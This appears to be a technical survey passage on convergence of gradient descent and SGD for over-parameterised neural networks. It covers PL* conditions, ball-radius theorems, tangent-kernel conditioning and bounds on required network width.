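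The ball condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, since training also succeeds at m = 4, where the condition fails. By symmetry, all neurons keep the same pair of weights (a, w), and gradient flow keeps a² − w² equal to 1. An exact fit needs aw = 1/√m = ½, which gives a ≈ 1.10 and w ≈ 0.46. This point is 0.93 from the start, and the kernel rises from 1 to about 1.41 on the way there. The condition fails only because the ball also contains points closer to the origin, and the flow moves away from these. The same calculation shows that training succeeds with a single neuron.

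The example also shows why convexity cannot replace PL*. With m = 1, the solutions form the hyperbola aw = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) are both solutions, but their midpoint (1.5, 0.75) gives a prediction of 1.125 instead of 1. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, and no piece of a hyperbola is convex, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of any solution. Liu and colleagues argue that this is typical of over-parameterised non-linear models, whose exact fits usually form a curved surface.

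### From the flow to finite steps

Gradient descent moves in jumps, so the proof has to account for what happens between two iterates. The simplest version, by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, covers any loss with minimum value 0. Suppose the loss satisfies PL* with constant μ and has smoothness constant H in the ball of radius √(8L(θ0)/μ). For the square loss this radius is 2‖r(θ0)‖/√μ. Then with η at most 1/H,

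L(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ · L(θ0),

and the whole path is no longer than the radius.

The proof follows √L again. One step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². A drop from L to a smaller value L′ lowers the square root by at least (L − L′)/(2√L), so √L falls by at least

η‖∇L‖²/(4√L) ≥ √(μ/8) · η‖∇L‖,

and η‖∇L‖ is the length of the step. This is half of what the flow achieves per unit of distance, so the ball must be twice as large. The estimate also holds for a step cut short at any point, which means that the exit argument works along each segment between two iterates.

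Their main theorem is specific to the square loss and uses the Jacobian. It assumes that the singular values of J lie between α and β in the ball of radius 4‖r(θ0)‖/α. It also limits how much J may vary. Either J differs by at most α²/(2β) between any two points of the ball, or J is Lipschitz and the step size is small enough to match. The reason for this assumption is the exact formula for one step,

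rₜ₊₁ = (I − η J̄Jᵀ) rₜ,

in which J is the Jacobian at θₜ and J̄ is its average over the segment from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. If J̄ were equal to J, the product would be the tangent kernel and the residual would shrink as in linear regression. The limit on the variation guarantees that J̄Jᵀ does at least half as much as the kernel would. With η at most 1/(2β²), the theorem then gives

‖rₜ‖² ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)ᵗ · ‖r(θ0)‖²

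and

‖rₜ‖ + (α/4) · (length of the path up to step t) ≤ ‖r(θ0)‖.

The second line is the flow's inequality with the coefficient √μ = α replaced by α/4. The variation of J reduces the coefficient by α/2, and the finite step size reduces it by another α/4. When J hardly varies and the steps are very small, the coefficient approaches α and the radius shrinks to ‖r(θ0)‖/α, the same as for the flow. However, smaller steps give a slower guaranteed rate per step.

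The same inequality shows that no step can cross the boundary. At step t the iterate is at least 4‖rₜ‖/α from the boundary, and the next step has length at most ηβ‖rₜ‖, which is smaller.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that PL* holds with constant μ in a ball of radius 2L_F‖r(θ0)‖/μ around θ0, where L_F is a Lipschitz constant for the prediction map, the function that takes the weights to the n predictions. Under this assumption, the ball contains a solution, and gradient descent reaches it at the rate (1 − ημ)ᵗ. The proof adds up the lengths of the steps. Each is at most ηL_F‖rₜ‖, and ‖rₜ‖ shrinks by the factor √(1 − ημ) per step, so the lengths are bounded by a geometric series with sum at most 2L_F‖r(θ0)‖/μ.

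With L_F = β and μ = α², the radius of Liu and colleagues becomes 2(β/α)·‖r(θ0)‖/α, which is β/α times the radius in the general theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. The extra factor arises because summing the series combines the fastest possible movement with the slowest possible fall in the loss. These do not occur together, since a large gradient also lowers the loss quickly, and an argument that tracks √L uses this fact. The radius of Liu and colleagues is smaller than the bound 4‖r(θ0)‖/α when β is less than 2α and larger when β is greater than 2α.

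In the one-point example, each theorem applies only above a certain width:

| Result | Radius of the ball | Smallest width m |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ | 16 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, any loss with minimum 0 | 2‖r(θ0)‖/√μ | 64 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, square loss | 4‖r(θ0)‖/α | 256 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2L_F‖r(θ0)‖/μ | 312 |

The widths differ by a factor of almost 20 because of constants in the proofs. Gradient descent with small steps fits the example at all these widths and at m = 1.

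### How close the nearest solution can be

In general, a ball much smaller than these cannot be guaranteed to contain a global minimum. Moving from θ0 to an exact fit changes the vector of predictions by ‖r(θ0)‖. Where the singular values of J are at most β, a move of length D changes the predictions by at most βD. Every exact fit is therefore at least ‖r(θ0)‖/β from θ0.

Gradient descent ends at most 4‖r(θ0)‖/α from θ0, and the nearest solution is at least ‖r(θ0)‖/β away, so gradient descent ends at most 4β/α times as far from θ0 as the nearest solution. With small steps and a nearly constant Jacobian, the factor is β/α. In linear regression, gradient descent finds exactly the nearest solution. For non-linear models, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove only that the solution it finds is within this factor of the smallest possible distance, but the same factor also bounds the length of the whole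 path.

In the one-point example, the distances from the start to the nearest solution and to the end of gradient flow agree much more closely than the theorem guarantees. At m = 100 and R = 1.13, β is 1.11, so every solution is at least 0.90 from the start. The nearest one is at distance 0.995, and gradient flow ends at distance 0.996. Even at m = 4, where the theorem doesn't apply, the distances are 0.92 and 0.93.

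Both bounds are the best possible given only α and β. For example, linear regression from the origin with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 10) has α = 1 and β = 10. If the targets are 1 and 0, the nearest solution is (1, 0), at distance ‖r(θ0)‖/α = 1. If the targets are 0 and 1, it is (0, 0.1), at distance ‖r(θ0)‖/β = 0.1. The solution is closer when the error lies in a direction that the weights can change easily.

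Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, studied the ratio of the path's length to the distance between the start and the solution for several classes of functions. Under the PL inequality, this ratio is at most of order √κ, where κ = H/μ is the condition number. They also prove a lower bound for this class of min(√d, κ^(1/4)), up to logarithms, where d is the number of parameters. For quadratics, the ratio is only of order min(√d, √(log κ)). With κ = 10,000, √κ is 100 but √(log κ) is about 3, so β/α can greatly overstate the detour in a nearly linear model. PL is still a strong assumption compared with convexity alone, under which their upper bound grows faster than exponentially in d.

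Both parts of the radius depend on the number of examples, n. If the examples are independent draws, ‖r(θ0)‖ grows like √n, and each additional example can only lower α and raise β. More data therefore requires a larger ball, in which the Jacobian can deteriorate more.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested for this effect by training a small convolutional network on 500 or 5,000 handwritten digits with the square loss. They repeated each experiment 20 times and plotted the length of the residual against the distance each layer had moved. The inequalities confine this curve to a wedge between two straight lines. The measured curves were nearly straight early in training and flattened later, and they flattened sooner with 5,000 digits. When the residual had fallen to a fifth of its initial length, the output layer had moved by 25% of its initial norm with 500 digits and by 50% with 5,000. The trend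 fits the theory, but they used the adaptive optimiser Adam on small batches, which the theorem does not cover, and did not measure α or β.

### Networks that meet the condition at any width

For most networks, checking the condition requires showing that the Jacobian barely changes within a ball of fixed radius when the network is very wide. The version in *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) is convenient here because its bounds on the singular values do not depend on the radius, so one can first choose R from the formula and then make the network wide enough for that R.

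Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also give a case where width does not matter. Suppose gradient descent trains only the input weights, the output weights form a fixed vector of length 1, the slope of the activation is always at least some γ > 0, and the n inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. The singular values of J are then at least γ times the smallest singular value of the data matrix, at every point of the parameter space. PL* therefore holds in a ball of any size, and gradient descent converges from any start with any number of neurons. The earlier examples of bad stationary points relied on zero output weights or inactive ReLUs, which these assumptions exclude.

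The restriction n ≤ d is severe, because even a linear model can fit such data exactly. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi say that in practice it seems to be enough for the number of weights, md, to exceed n by a constant factor, and they call the gap between this and their theorem huge. They come closer to closing the gap in a related problem, where the model is a matrix product ΘΘᵀ with Θ of size d × r. If the inputs are random Gaussian and Θ starts at the right scale, their ball argument works for arbitrary targets when n is below a constant times the number of parameters, dr.

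The ball argument also applies to models that cannot fit the data exactly. Liu and colleagues require the inequality only at points of the ball where the loss is at least ε. Gradient descent then decreases the loss geometrically until it drops below ε, which takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). Below that level the loss can have any shape, including local minima, so the result covers training that stops early.

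### Stochastic gradient descent in the ball

In practice, each step usually uses one example or a small batch, drawn at random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with single examples replaces ∇L with the gradient of one term, rᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ). This gradient points in the same direction as ∇L on average, but it may point elsewhere at any individual step.

Suppose a linear model has two nearly parallel inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with current residuals 1 and −1. The gradients of the two loss terms are (1, 0) and (−1, −0.1), which nearly cancel and sum to (0, −0.1). A step of size η on the first example changes the residuals to 1 − η and −1 − η and raises the loss from 1 to 1 + η². Each step is about η long, but most of the movement is back and forth.

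The proof for gradient descent does not work here, because it requires the residual to fall with every unit of distance the weights travel. A loss that falls on average would be enough, but PL* guarantees this only inside the ball. An unlucky run of steps could carry the weights outside, where the guarantee no longer holds, so the proof has to bound the probability that they ever leave.

At an exact fit every residual is zero, so every single-example gradient is zero as well. The noise in SGD therefore goes to zero with the loss, and SGD can converge with a constant step size.

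Oymak and Soltanolkotabi first consider the quantity

Vₜ = cα‖θₜ − θ0‖ + ‖rₜ‖,

with a constant c. If its expected value after the next step never exceeded its current value, V would be a supermartingale, the mathematical model of a game that is fair or unfavourable to the player. A non-negative supermartingale exceeds C times its initial value at any time, over an unlimited number of steps, with probability at most 1/C. That would keep the distance from θ0 bounded with high probability.

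But V is not a supermartingale unless c is very small. Close to θ0, a step in any direction increases the distance by nearly its full length, so the noise raises the distance term by more than the residual term falls. Farther away, steps towards and away from θ0 largely offset each other, so only the average step matters, and it can be much shorter.

Their solution is to measure the distance to many points instead of one. They place K anchor points around θ0, each at least ‖r(θ0)‖/α from all the others, and use

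Vₜ = 12‖rₜ‖ + (α/K) · Σₗ ‖θₜ − pₗ‖.

The weights can be close to at most one anchor at a time, so the troublesome term contributes only 1/K of the average. About √n·β/α anchors are enough to make this contribution harmless. A ball in p dimensions has room for exponentially many anchors, so they are easy to place when there are more parameters than examples.

V is a supermartingale only inside the ball, so the proof stops the process when it first leaves and holds V constant from then on. The stopped process is a supermartingale without any assumption about the loss outside the ball, and the bound on its maximum limits the probability that the original process ever leaves.

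The resulting theorem uses a ball of radius ν‖r(θ0)‖/α. With probability at least 1 − (4/ν)(β/α)^(1/p), SGD never leaves this ball, and on this event the expected squared residual shrinks by the factor 1 − ηα²/(2n) per step. For a network with thousands of weights, (β/α)^(1/p) is close to 1, so the bound on the probability of failure is about 4/ν. Lowering this bound to 10% requires ν = 40. In the one-point example, which has no noise of its own, a ball 40 times larger would raise the required width from 16 to 25,600. The permitted step size is also proportional to 1/ν. Apart from these factors, n steps of SGD reduce the squared residual about as much as one step of full gradient descent, which uses the same number of gradient evaluations.

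Liu and colleagues give a shorter proof. If the expected loss falls geometrically, so does the expected length of the steps, and the expected length of the whole path is at most 2n√(2hL(θ0))/μ, where h is the smoothness constant of a single term of the loss. By Markov's inequality, a ball of radius 2n√(2hL(θ0))/(μδ) around θ0 therefore contains the whole path with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof first assumes PL* everywhere and restricts the assumption to the ball at the end; it would be cleaner to stop the process when it first leaves the ball. The radius is larger than that of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi by a factor of order n√h/α, and when each step uses a single example, the permitted step size is only μ/(n²h²). In both theorems the radius grows like 1/δ, because both proofs use a Markov-type inequality.

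### Noise in continuous time

Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which is roughly to SGD what gradient flow is to gradient descent. As in SGD, the noise depends on the weights and vanishes when the network fits the data exactly. They multiply the network's output by a factor c and start from a network that outputs 0. The larger c is, the less the weights need to move to fit the data.

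Their proof tracks the logarithm of the excess loss until the first exit from a ball in which the kernel stays well conditioned. The gradient lowers the logarithm at a constant rate. The noise raises it at a rate that depends on the curvature of the loss, which the theorem assumes is at most half the downward rate. The expected loss therefore falls exponentially until the exit, at half the rate it would without noise. The expected distance from the start is of order 1/c, so by Markov's inequality the probability of leaving the ball is also of order 1/c.

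The final bound does not go to zero because a few runs leave the ball. The expected loss at time t is at most an exponentially decaying term plus a remainder of order c^(−1/q), for any q > 1. The result applies to two-layer tanh networks in which only the input weights are trained, if the networks are wide enough to satisfy the curvature assumption.

In a test with 600 tanh neurons, 800 examples and 16 inputs, Oberweis and Cayci varied c from 1/8 to 256. With large c, the weights stayed near their starting point and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue levelled off above zero, while at c = 1/8 the eigenvalue kept falling slowly. The exponential rate was slow in practice because the eigenvalue was very small at the start.

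### The final rate

The ball theorems show that the weights reach a solution, but they underestimate how fast training becomes near the end. Kassing and Kruse (2026), in *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition*, studied this last phase. They assume that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and satisfies PL near a minimum, and that the mean squared noise is at most σ times the excess loss. Once the iterates enter a small enough neighbourhood of the minimum, they converge, with probability as close to 1 as desired, and the excess loss eventually shrinks per step by a factor arbitrarily close to

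max{(1 − ημ)² + η²σμ/2, (1 − ηH)² + η²σH/2}.

This factor is the best possible for strongly convex quadratics with the same constants, even though the loss need not be convex near the minimum.

The proof uses Rebjock and Boumal's result that the minimisers near such a point form a smooth surface. Moving along the surface does not change the loss, and in the perpendicular directions the loss is nearly a sum of separate one-dimensional quadratics. The standard PL proof is pessimistic because it combines the slow progress of the flattest direction with the curvature of the steepest one, as if both occurred in the same direction. Treating the directions separately avoids this.

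The gain is moderate without noise. For H/μ = 100, the usual PL proof guarantees a factor of 0.99 per step at the best step size, and the new result guarantees 0.961, so training needs about a quarter as many steps. With noise, the gain can be much larger. For H = 1, μ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the earlier bound allows step sizes up to 0.04 and gives a factor of 0.9998 at best. The new bound allows step sizes up to 1.33 and gives 0.982, so training needs about 1/90 as many steps.

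Kassing and Kruse do not show that training enters the neighbourhood. For gradient descent on a smooth network, the ball theorems imply that it does, because they guarantee convergence to a solution at which PL* holds. The result does not cover ReLU networks, because their loss is not twice differentiable.

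## 2020: why wide networks satisfy PL near a random start

Applying a ball theorem to a network requires showing that PL* holds throughout a large enough ball around θ0. Liu and colleagues gave a general argument for smooth activations. At a random start, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is positive, and in a wide network the second derivatives are so small that the kernel hardly changes nearby. They used PL* because convexity can fail right next to a solution, as the hyperbola of exact fits in the one-point example showed.

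### No convex neighbourhood

Fitting all n examples exactly means solving n equations in p unknowns, where p is the number of trainable weights. If p exceeds n and the Jacobian J has full rank at a solution, the solutions around it form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. With fewer weights than examples, minima are typically isolated points, and the loss is convex near each of them. If the solutions form a curved surface, the loss cannot be convex around them. In a network with one hidden layer and a single output, no local or global minimum is isolated if there are at least 2(n + 1) neurons and both layers are trained.

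The second derivatives of the loss show where convexity breaks down. For the square loss,

∇²L = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of prediction i, its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. At a solution every rᵢ is zero and only JᵀJ remains. It has rank at most n, so the loss has no curvature in at least p − n directions. Let v be one of these directions, chosen so that some prediction curves along it. A small step away from the solution makes the residuals non-zero and brings in the second term. A step the opposite way gives that term the opposite sign. Along v, JᵀJ grows only with the square of the step, so for a suitable step the loss curves downwards along v on one of the two sides, however small the step is.

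Such a v exists whenever one of the Hᵢ has rank above 2n. In a two-layer tanh network with fixed output weights, the rank of Hᵢ is the number of neurons with wₖ·xᵢ ≠ 0, so slightly more than 2n neurons are normally enough.

Liu and colleagues state the result for any solution at which J is not zero, but this assumption is slightly too weak. Suppose the two predictions are ‖θ‖² and θ₁, and both targets are 0. The loss ½(‖θ‖⁴ + θ₁²) is convex, even though J is not zero at the solution θ = 0 and the first prediction has a Hessian of full rank. The argument works only if J has full rank at the solution, and here J has rank 1 instead of 2. Assuming full rank is only a small added restriction, since PL* for arbitrary targets requires it anyway.

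### Where the kernel loses rank

Because ½‖∇L‖² = ½rᵀKr, the smallest eigenvalue of K(θ) is the largest PL* constant at θ that works for every choice of targets. If this eigenvalue is zero, some targets give a non-zero residual with Kr = 0, so the gradient vanishes although the loss does not. For particular targets, the inequality can hold with a larger constant, because rᵀKr may be greater than the smallest eigenvalue times ‖r‖².

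K has the same rank as J, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero exactly on the singular set, which consists of the weights at which J has rank below n. An n-by-p matrix loses rank when its entries satisfy p − n + 1 independent conditions. The parameter space has dimension p, so counting equations suggests that the singular set has dimension n − 1, no matter how many weights the network has. The one-point example from the ball theorems fits this count, since n = 1 and for every width the singular set is just the origin, which has dimension 0.

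Liu and colleagues conclude that an over-parameterised loss should satisfy PL*, with a small enough μ, over most of the parameter space. This argument is heuristic because it treats J as a typical matrix, which it may not be. For example, a ReLU network has regions where every neuron is inactive, and two identical inputs give J two identical rows everywhere. The count also gives no value for μ.

For a rough idea of the conditioning, they consider a J with independent Gaussian entries. The expected value of log κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K, is then below 2 log(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5. With 1,000 examples, this bound is 17.4 at 1,001 weights, 6.4 at 2,000 and 5.2 at 10,000, so most of the improvement comes from the first doubling. A network's kernel is usually worse conditioned, because similar inputs produce similar rows.

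### Second derivatives that shrink with width

To bound μ in a ball, we take the two-layer network with output weights aₖ fixed at random signs, +1 or −1, and inputs of length 1. We assume the activation has |σ′| ≤ B and |σ″| ≤ C everywhere. For tanh, B = 1 and C ≈ 0.77.

The derivative of the prediction with respect to wₖ is aₖσ′(wₖ·x)x/√m. Differentiating it again with respect to the weights of another neuron gives zero, because each term of the network's sum contains only one neuron. The Hessian of a prediction is therefore block-diagonal, with one d-by-d block per neuron:

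H = (1/√m) · diag(a₁σ″(w₁·x)xxᵀ, …, aₘσ″(wₘ·x)xxᵀ).

The spectral norm of a block-diagonal matrix is that of its largest block, and xxᵀ has norm 1, so

‖H‖ ≤ C/√m.

This bound holds at every θ, not only near the start.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, do this calculation for one-dimensional inputs and ask why the gradient does not shrink as well. The gradient's squared length is the average of σ′(wₖ·x)² over the neurons, which stays of order 1 at any width. The gradient adds up the contributions of all neurons, whereas the norm of the Hessian depends only on its largest block. Suppose every neuron moves by 1/√m in the direction that raises the prediction, so that the total distance is 1. To first order, each of the m neurons changes the prediction by about 1/m, for a total of order 1. The second-order changes are about 1/m^(3/2) each and add up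 to only about 1/√m.

In any ball of fixed radius, a very wide network is therefore almost linear in its weights, though not in its inputs. They call this the transition to linearity, and prove that the tangent kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights.

Many accounts had attributed the constant kernel to how little each weight moves, but the error of the linear approximation depends on the total Euclidean distance, which does not shrink. The paper also separates the effect from that of scaling up the output. A model stays close to its linear approximation when

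‖r(θ0)‖ · ‖H‖/‖∇f‖²

is small. Multiplying the output of a network that starts at zero by a large constant has the same effect as shrinking the targets, which makes the first factor small. A large width makes the second factor small and leaves the targets alone.

### A sufficient width for two layers

The Hessian bound now gives a width at which PL* holds in a large enough ball. Let λ0 > 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of K(θ0), and consider gradient flow, which needs a ball of radius R = ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ. Each row of J is the gradient of one prediction, and within the ball it changes by at most CR/√m. With n rows,

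‖J(θ) − J(θ0)‖ ≤ CR√(n/m).

Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the kernel. The difference K(θ) − K(θ0) is the sum of two products, each containing J(θ) − J(θ0) once and a Jacobian once. The rows of J have length at most B, so its norm is at most B√n, and

‖K(θ) − K(θ0)‖ ≤ 2BCnR/√m.

If the right-hand side is at most λ0/2, PL* holds in the ball with μ = λ0/2. Substituting R² = 2‖r(θ0)‖²/λ0 gives the condition

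m ≥ 32B²C²n²‖r(θ0)‖²/λ0³.

If the activation is tanh and the targets lie between −1 and 1, the expected squared error of each initial prediction is at most 2 because the output signs are random. By Markov's inequality, ‖r(θ0)‖² is at most 2n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed δ, the required width is of order n³/λ0³.

One can also bound the singular values of J directly, in the spirit of the ball theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. The smallest singular value starts at √λ0 and cannot change by more than ‖J(θ) − J(θ0)‖. To keep it above √λ0/2, it is enough that CR√(n/m) ≤ √λ0/2. PL* then holds with μ = λ0/4, the radius is 2‖r(θ0)‖/√λ0, and the condition becomes

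m ≥ 16C²n‖r(θ0)‖²/λ0²,

which is of order n²/λ0².

Both calculations use the same bound on J, but in different ways. For a unit vector u, uᵀKu equals ‖Jᵀu‖². The kernel bound multiplies the change in J by the largest singular value, which allows ‖Jᵀu‖ to be as large as B√n, but in the direction of the smallest eigenvalue ‖Jᵀu‖ is only √λ0. This overestimate increases the required width by a factor of order n/λ0.

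The gap is larger for gradient descent with finite steps. Liu and colleagues' radius, 2L_F‖r(θ0)‖/μ, raises the kernel-based width to order n⁴/λ0⁴. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's radius, 4‖r(θ0)‖/α with α = √λ0/2, only multiplies the width by 16. At that width, J varies so little that their theorem allows its largest step size, 1/(2β²).

The following values are for tanh with n = 1,000, λ0 = 0.1 and ‖r(θ0)‖² = n:

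| Training | Quantity bounded | Order of the width | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Kernel K | n³/λ0³ | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Gradient flow | Singular values of J | n²/λ0² | 9.5 × 10⁸ |
| Gradient descent | Kernel K | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gradient descent | Singular values of J | n²/λ0² | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

For the same values, the n⁶/λ0⁴ term in the first ReLU proof is 10²², before multiplying by its constant. Even the smallest number in the table is far larger than the width networks need in practice.

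With the singular-value argument, keeping the kernel well conditioned during training requires of order n²/λ0² neurons, up to a logarithmic factor. This is about as many as are needed for the kernel to be well conditioned at the start. The ReLU proof required far more neurons.

The factor √n in the bound on J is also larger than necessary. Because every row of J is built from an input, we can replace √n with ‖X‖, the largest singular value of the data matrix, which is at most √n and often much smaller. For n random inputs in d ≤ n dimensions, ‖X‖² is of order n/d, and the condition becomes md ≥ n²/λ0², up to constants. If λ0 does not shrink as n grows, the number of weights, md, must be of order n². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) had already reached a condition of this form for smooth activations in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, where they showed that gradient descent converges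 once the square root of the number of weights exceeds n.

### The theorem for deep networks

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues covers networks with L hidden layers in which all layers train. The weights start as independent standard normal variables, and m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. In a ball of radius R, the Hessian of each prediction then has norm of order R^(3L)/√m, up to logarithms. Suppose the network applies a function φ to its output whose slope is at least ρ > 0 in absolute value. For any μ between 0 and λ0ρ², PL* holds with constant μ throughout the ball, with high probability, if m is at least of order

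nR^(6L+2)/(λ0 − μ/ρ²)²,

again up to logarithms. Here λ0 belongs to the network without φ, and a linear output has ρ = 1.

The power of R comes from the same steps as before. The change in the kernel is proportional to R times the norm of the Hessian, which is R^(3L+1)/√m, so the required m grows as R^(6L+2). With one hidden layer the power is 8, compared with 2 in the calculation above, because the Hessian bound for deep networks grows with R, while the bound C/√m for fixed output weights holds at any distance.

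With a radius of order 1/μ, the ball contains a solution and gradient descent reaches it. The required width is then of order n/(μ^(6L+2)(λ0 − μ/ρ²)²). This understates how fast the width can grow with n, because the proof tracks only how each quantity depends on the width. The radius also depends on L_F and ‖r(θ0)‖, which can each grow like √n. With these factors included, the required width for one hidden layer with a linear output and μ = λ0/2 is roughly n¹⁰/λ0¹⁰. The theorem shows that some finite width is enough, but the width it requires is unrealistically large.

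The result extends to convolutional networks, where width means the number of channels, and to residual networks. The proof requires twice differentiable activations, which excludes the ReLU, though Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold for it too. In the survey *Fit without fear* (2021), Belkin calls the use of Hessian bounds powerful "if somewhat crude".

### When the output is non-linear

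A non-linear function at the output shows that PL* does not depend on a nearly constant kernel. Let the network predict φ(f), where f is a wide network with a linear output. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the new prediction is

φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ + φ′(f)H.

The second term shrinks like 1/√m, but the first has norm |φ″(f)|·‖∇f‖², which does not depend on the width. The transition to linearity therefore fails, even though the weights can move exactly as before.

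The kernel becomes DKD, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries φ′(f(xᵢ)). If these slopes are at least ρ in absolute value, then for any unit vector u

uᵀDKDu ≥ λ_min(K)·‖Du‖² ≥ ρ²λ_min(K).

PL* thus still holds, with its constant multiplied by ρ². The same is true after any transformation of the predictions whose Jacobian has all singular values at least ρ.

The function φ(z) = z + ½ sin z has slope between ½ and 3/2. Suppose f starts at 0 for an example whose target is π. The slope there is 3/2, so the example's diagonal entry in the kernel of φ(f) is 9/4 times the entry for f. An exact fit requires f = π, where the slope is ½ and the factor is ¼. The entry therefore falls by a factor of about 9 during training, however wide the network is, but PL* still holds throughout with at least a quarter of the constant for f. Because the constant is smaller, gradient flow needs a ball up to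 twice as large, so the network must be wider.

Liu and colleagues tested the contrast on 60 points with one-dimensional inputs in three clusters, around −10, 0 and 10. They trained networks with 30 to 1,000,000 neurons until the loss was below 10⁻⁴ and recorded the largest relative change in the kernel, averaged over ten runs. With a linear output, the change approached zero as the networks got wider. With a softmax output, which turns the outputs into class probabilities, or with a smooth function called swish, the kernel changed substantially even in the widest networks. The linear and softmax versions had the same weights throughout training, so the difference cannot come from how far the weights moved. The hidden neurons were ReLUs, which the theorems do not cover.

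A narrow hidden layer between wide ones also prevents the transition to linearity. In a network with two layers of 10,000 neurons and a bottleneck between them, the change in the kernel was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the bottleneck's width. PL* can hold here too, because the kernel of the whole network is the kernel of the part above the bottleneck plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The upper part therefore only needs to be well conditioned on the inputs it receives, which requires the bottleneck to keep different examples apart.

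### Losses that do not reach zero

The condition on the slope of φ excludes some common choices, such as the sigmoid, whose slope approaches 0 as its output approaches 0 or 1. The result still applies if the slope stays above ρ at every value the output takes in the ball, which is possible when the targets lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, causes a more basic problem because, as Belkin points out in *Fit without fear*, it reaches zero only when the outputs are infinite. Training that continues long enough therefore leaves every ball of fixed radius, and no finite width keeps the network nearly linear along the whole path. PL* also fails. With a single example and a small loss ε, the squared gradient is of order ε², so no fixed μ satisfies the inequality. The survey also cites experiments in which networks trained with the square loss slightly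 outperformed the same architectures trained with cross-entropy on most of the classification tasks tested, so the theory's focus on the square loss is less restrictive than it seems.

The square loss can also fail to reach zero, if no exact fit exists. For this case Liu and colleagues use the relaxed condition mentioned with the ball theorems, which requires the inequality only where the loss is at least ε. In the simplest example, a model with one weight predicts θ for two examples with targets 0.9 and 1.1. Its loss is (θ − 1)² + 0.01, and

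½‖∇L‖² = 2(θ − 1)² = 2(L − 0.01).

Wherever L is at least 0.02, the right-hand side is at least L, so the relaxed condition holds with ε = 0.02 and μ = 1. The same reasoning applies to any loss with a positive minimum L* that satisfies the ordinary PL inequality. Wherever L ≥ 2L*, the excess loss L − L* is at least half of L, so the relaxed condition holds with ε = 2L* and μ equal to half the PL constant.

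In this example there are fewer weights than examples, so K is singular everywhere and its smallest eigenvalue gives no information. The relaxed condition holds because, while the loss is large, most of the residual lies in a direction that the weight can change. The disagreement between the two targets remains at the end because no value of θ can remove it.

Liu and colleagues were thinking of very large models, some of which have billions of weights but train on so much data that an exact fit may not exist. They conjecture that training such a model begins as if it were over-parameterised and leaves this regime only once the loss is small, and that with early stopping the whole path may satisfy the relaxed condition. They offer no measurements to support this. Checking the smallest eigenvalue of K would not settle the question, because the relaxed condition depends on the direction of the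 residual along the path.

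## Since 2019: how wide the network must be

The first ReLU proof required on the order of n⁶/λ0⁴ neurons to keep the tangent kernel well conditioned throughout training. Later proofs lowered the power of n to 2, and it can be lowered to 1 if the output weights are also trained. The reduction comes partly from sharper estimates and partly from changing the scale of the network's output.

### The lowest possible width

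To fit n arbitrary targets exactly, a network needs at least n trainable weights. If only the first layer is trained, a network with m neurons and input dimension d has md trainable weights, so it needs at least n/d neurons. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested how close gradient descent comes to this minimum. They trained networks on random inputs with random targets, using either the ReLU or softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is a smooth version of the ReLU. With 100 examples, they varied both the number of neurons and the input dimension up to 25, with ten runs for each combination. The boundary between failure and success closely followed the curve md = n, and followed it even more closely with 200 examples.

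Random inputs are a favourable case. If all the inputs lie in one plane, only two directions of each neuron's weight vector affect the predictions, so the first layer needs at least n/2 neurons whatever d is. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) accordingly gives a lower bound of order n neurons for worst-case inputs. *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019) lists two open problems credited to Yin Tat Lee: whether order n neurons are enough for ReLU networks, and whether order n weights are enough.

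### A well-conditioned start

The first ReLU proof bounded the n² entries of K(θ0) one at a time, and therefore needed about n²/λ0² neurons before training even began. But K(θ0) is an average of m independent random matrices, one per neuron, and matrix versions of the Chernoff bound control the smallest eigenvalue of such an average directly. This way Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need only

m ≥ 20B²‖X‖² log n / λ0,

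where B is the largest slope of the activation and ‖X‖ is again the largest singular value of the data matrix. If n > d and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, ‖X‖² is about n/d, so (n/λ0) log n weights are enough, up to a constant, which is close to the floor. The rest of the width in the published bounds serves to keep the kernel well conditioned during training.

### Fewer neurons for the ReLU

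Du and colleagues added up the changes in all n² entries of K, which let each neuron move a distance R of order λ0/n². Song and Yang take the square root of the sum of the squared changes instead. If every entry changes by R, this gives nR rather than n²R, so each neuron may move n times as far. The distance neurons must move in training shrinks like 1/√m, so the required width falls by a factor of n², to n⁴/λ0⁴. Song and Yang also replace Markov's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the independence of the neurons. The failure probability δ then enters the width as log³(n/δ) instead of 1/δ³.

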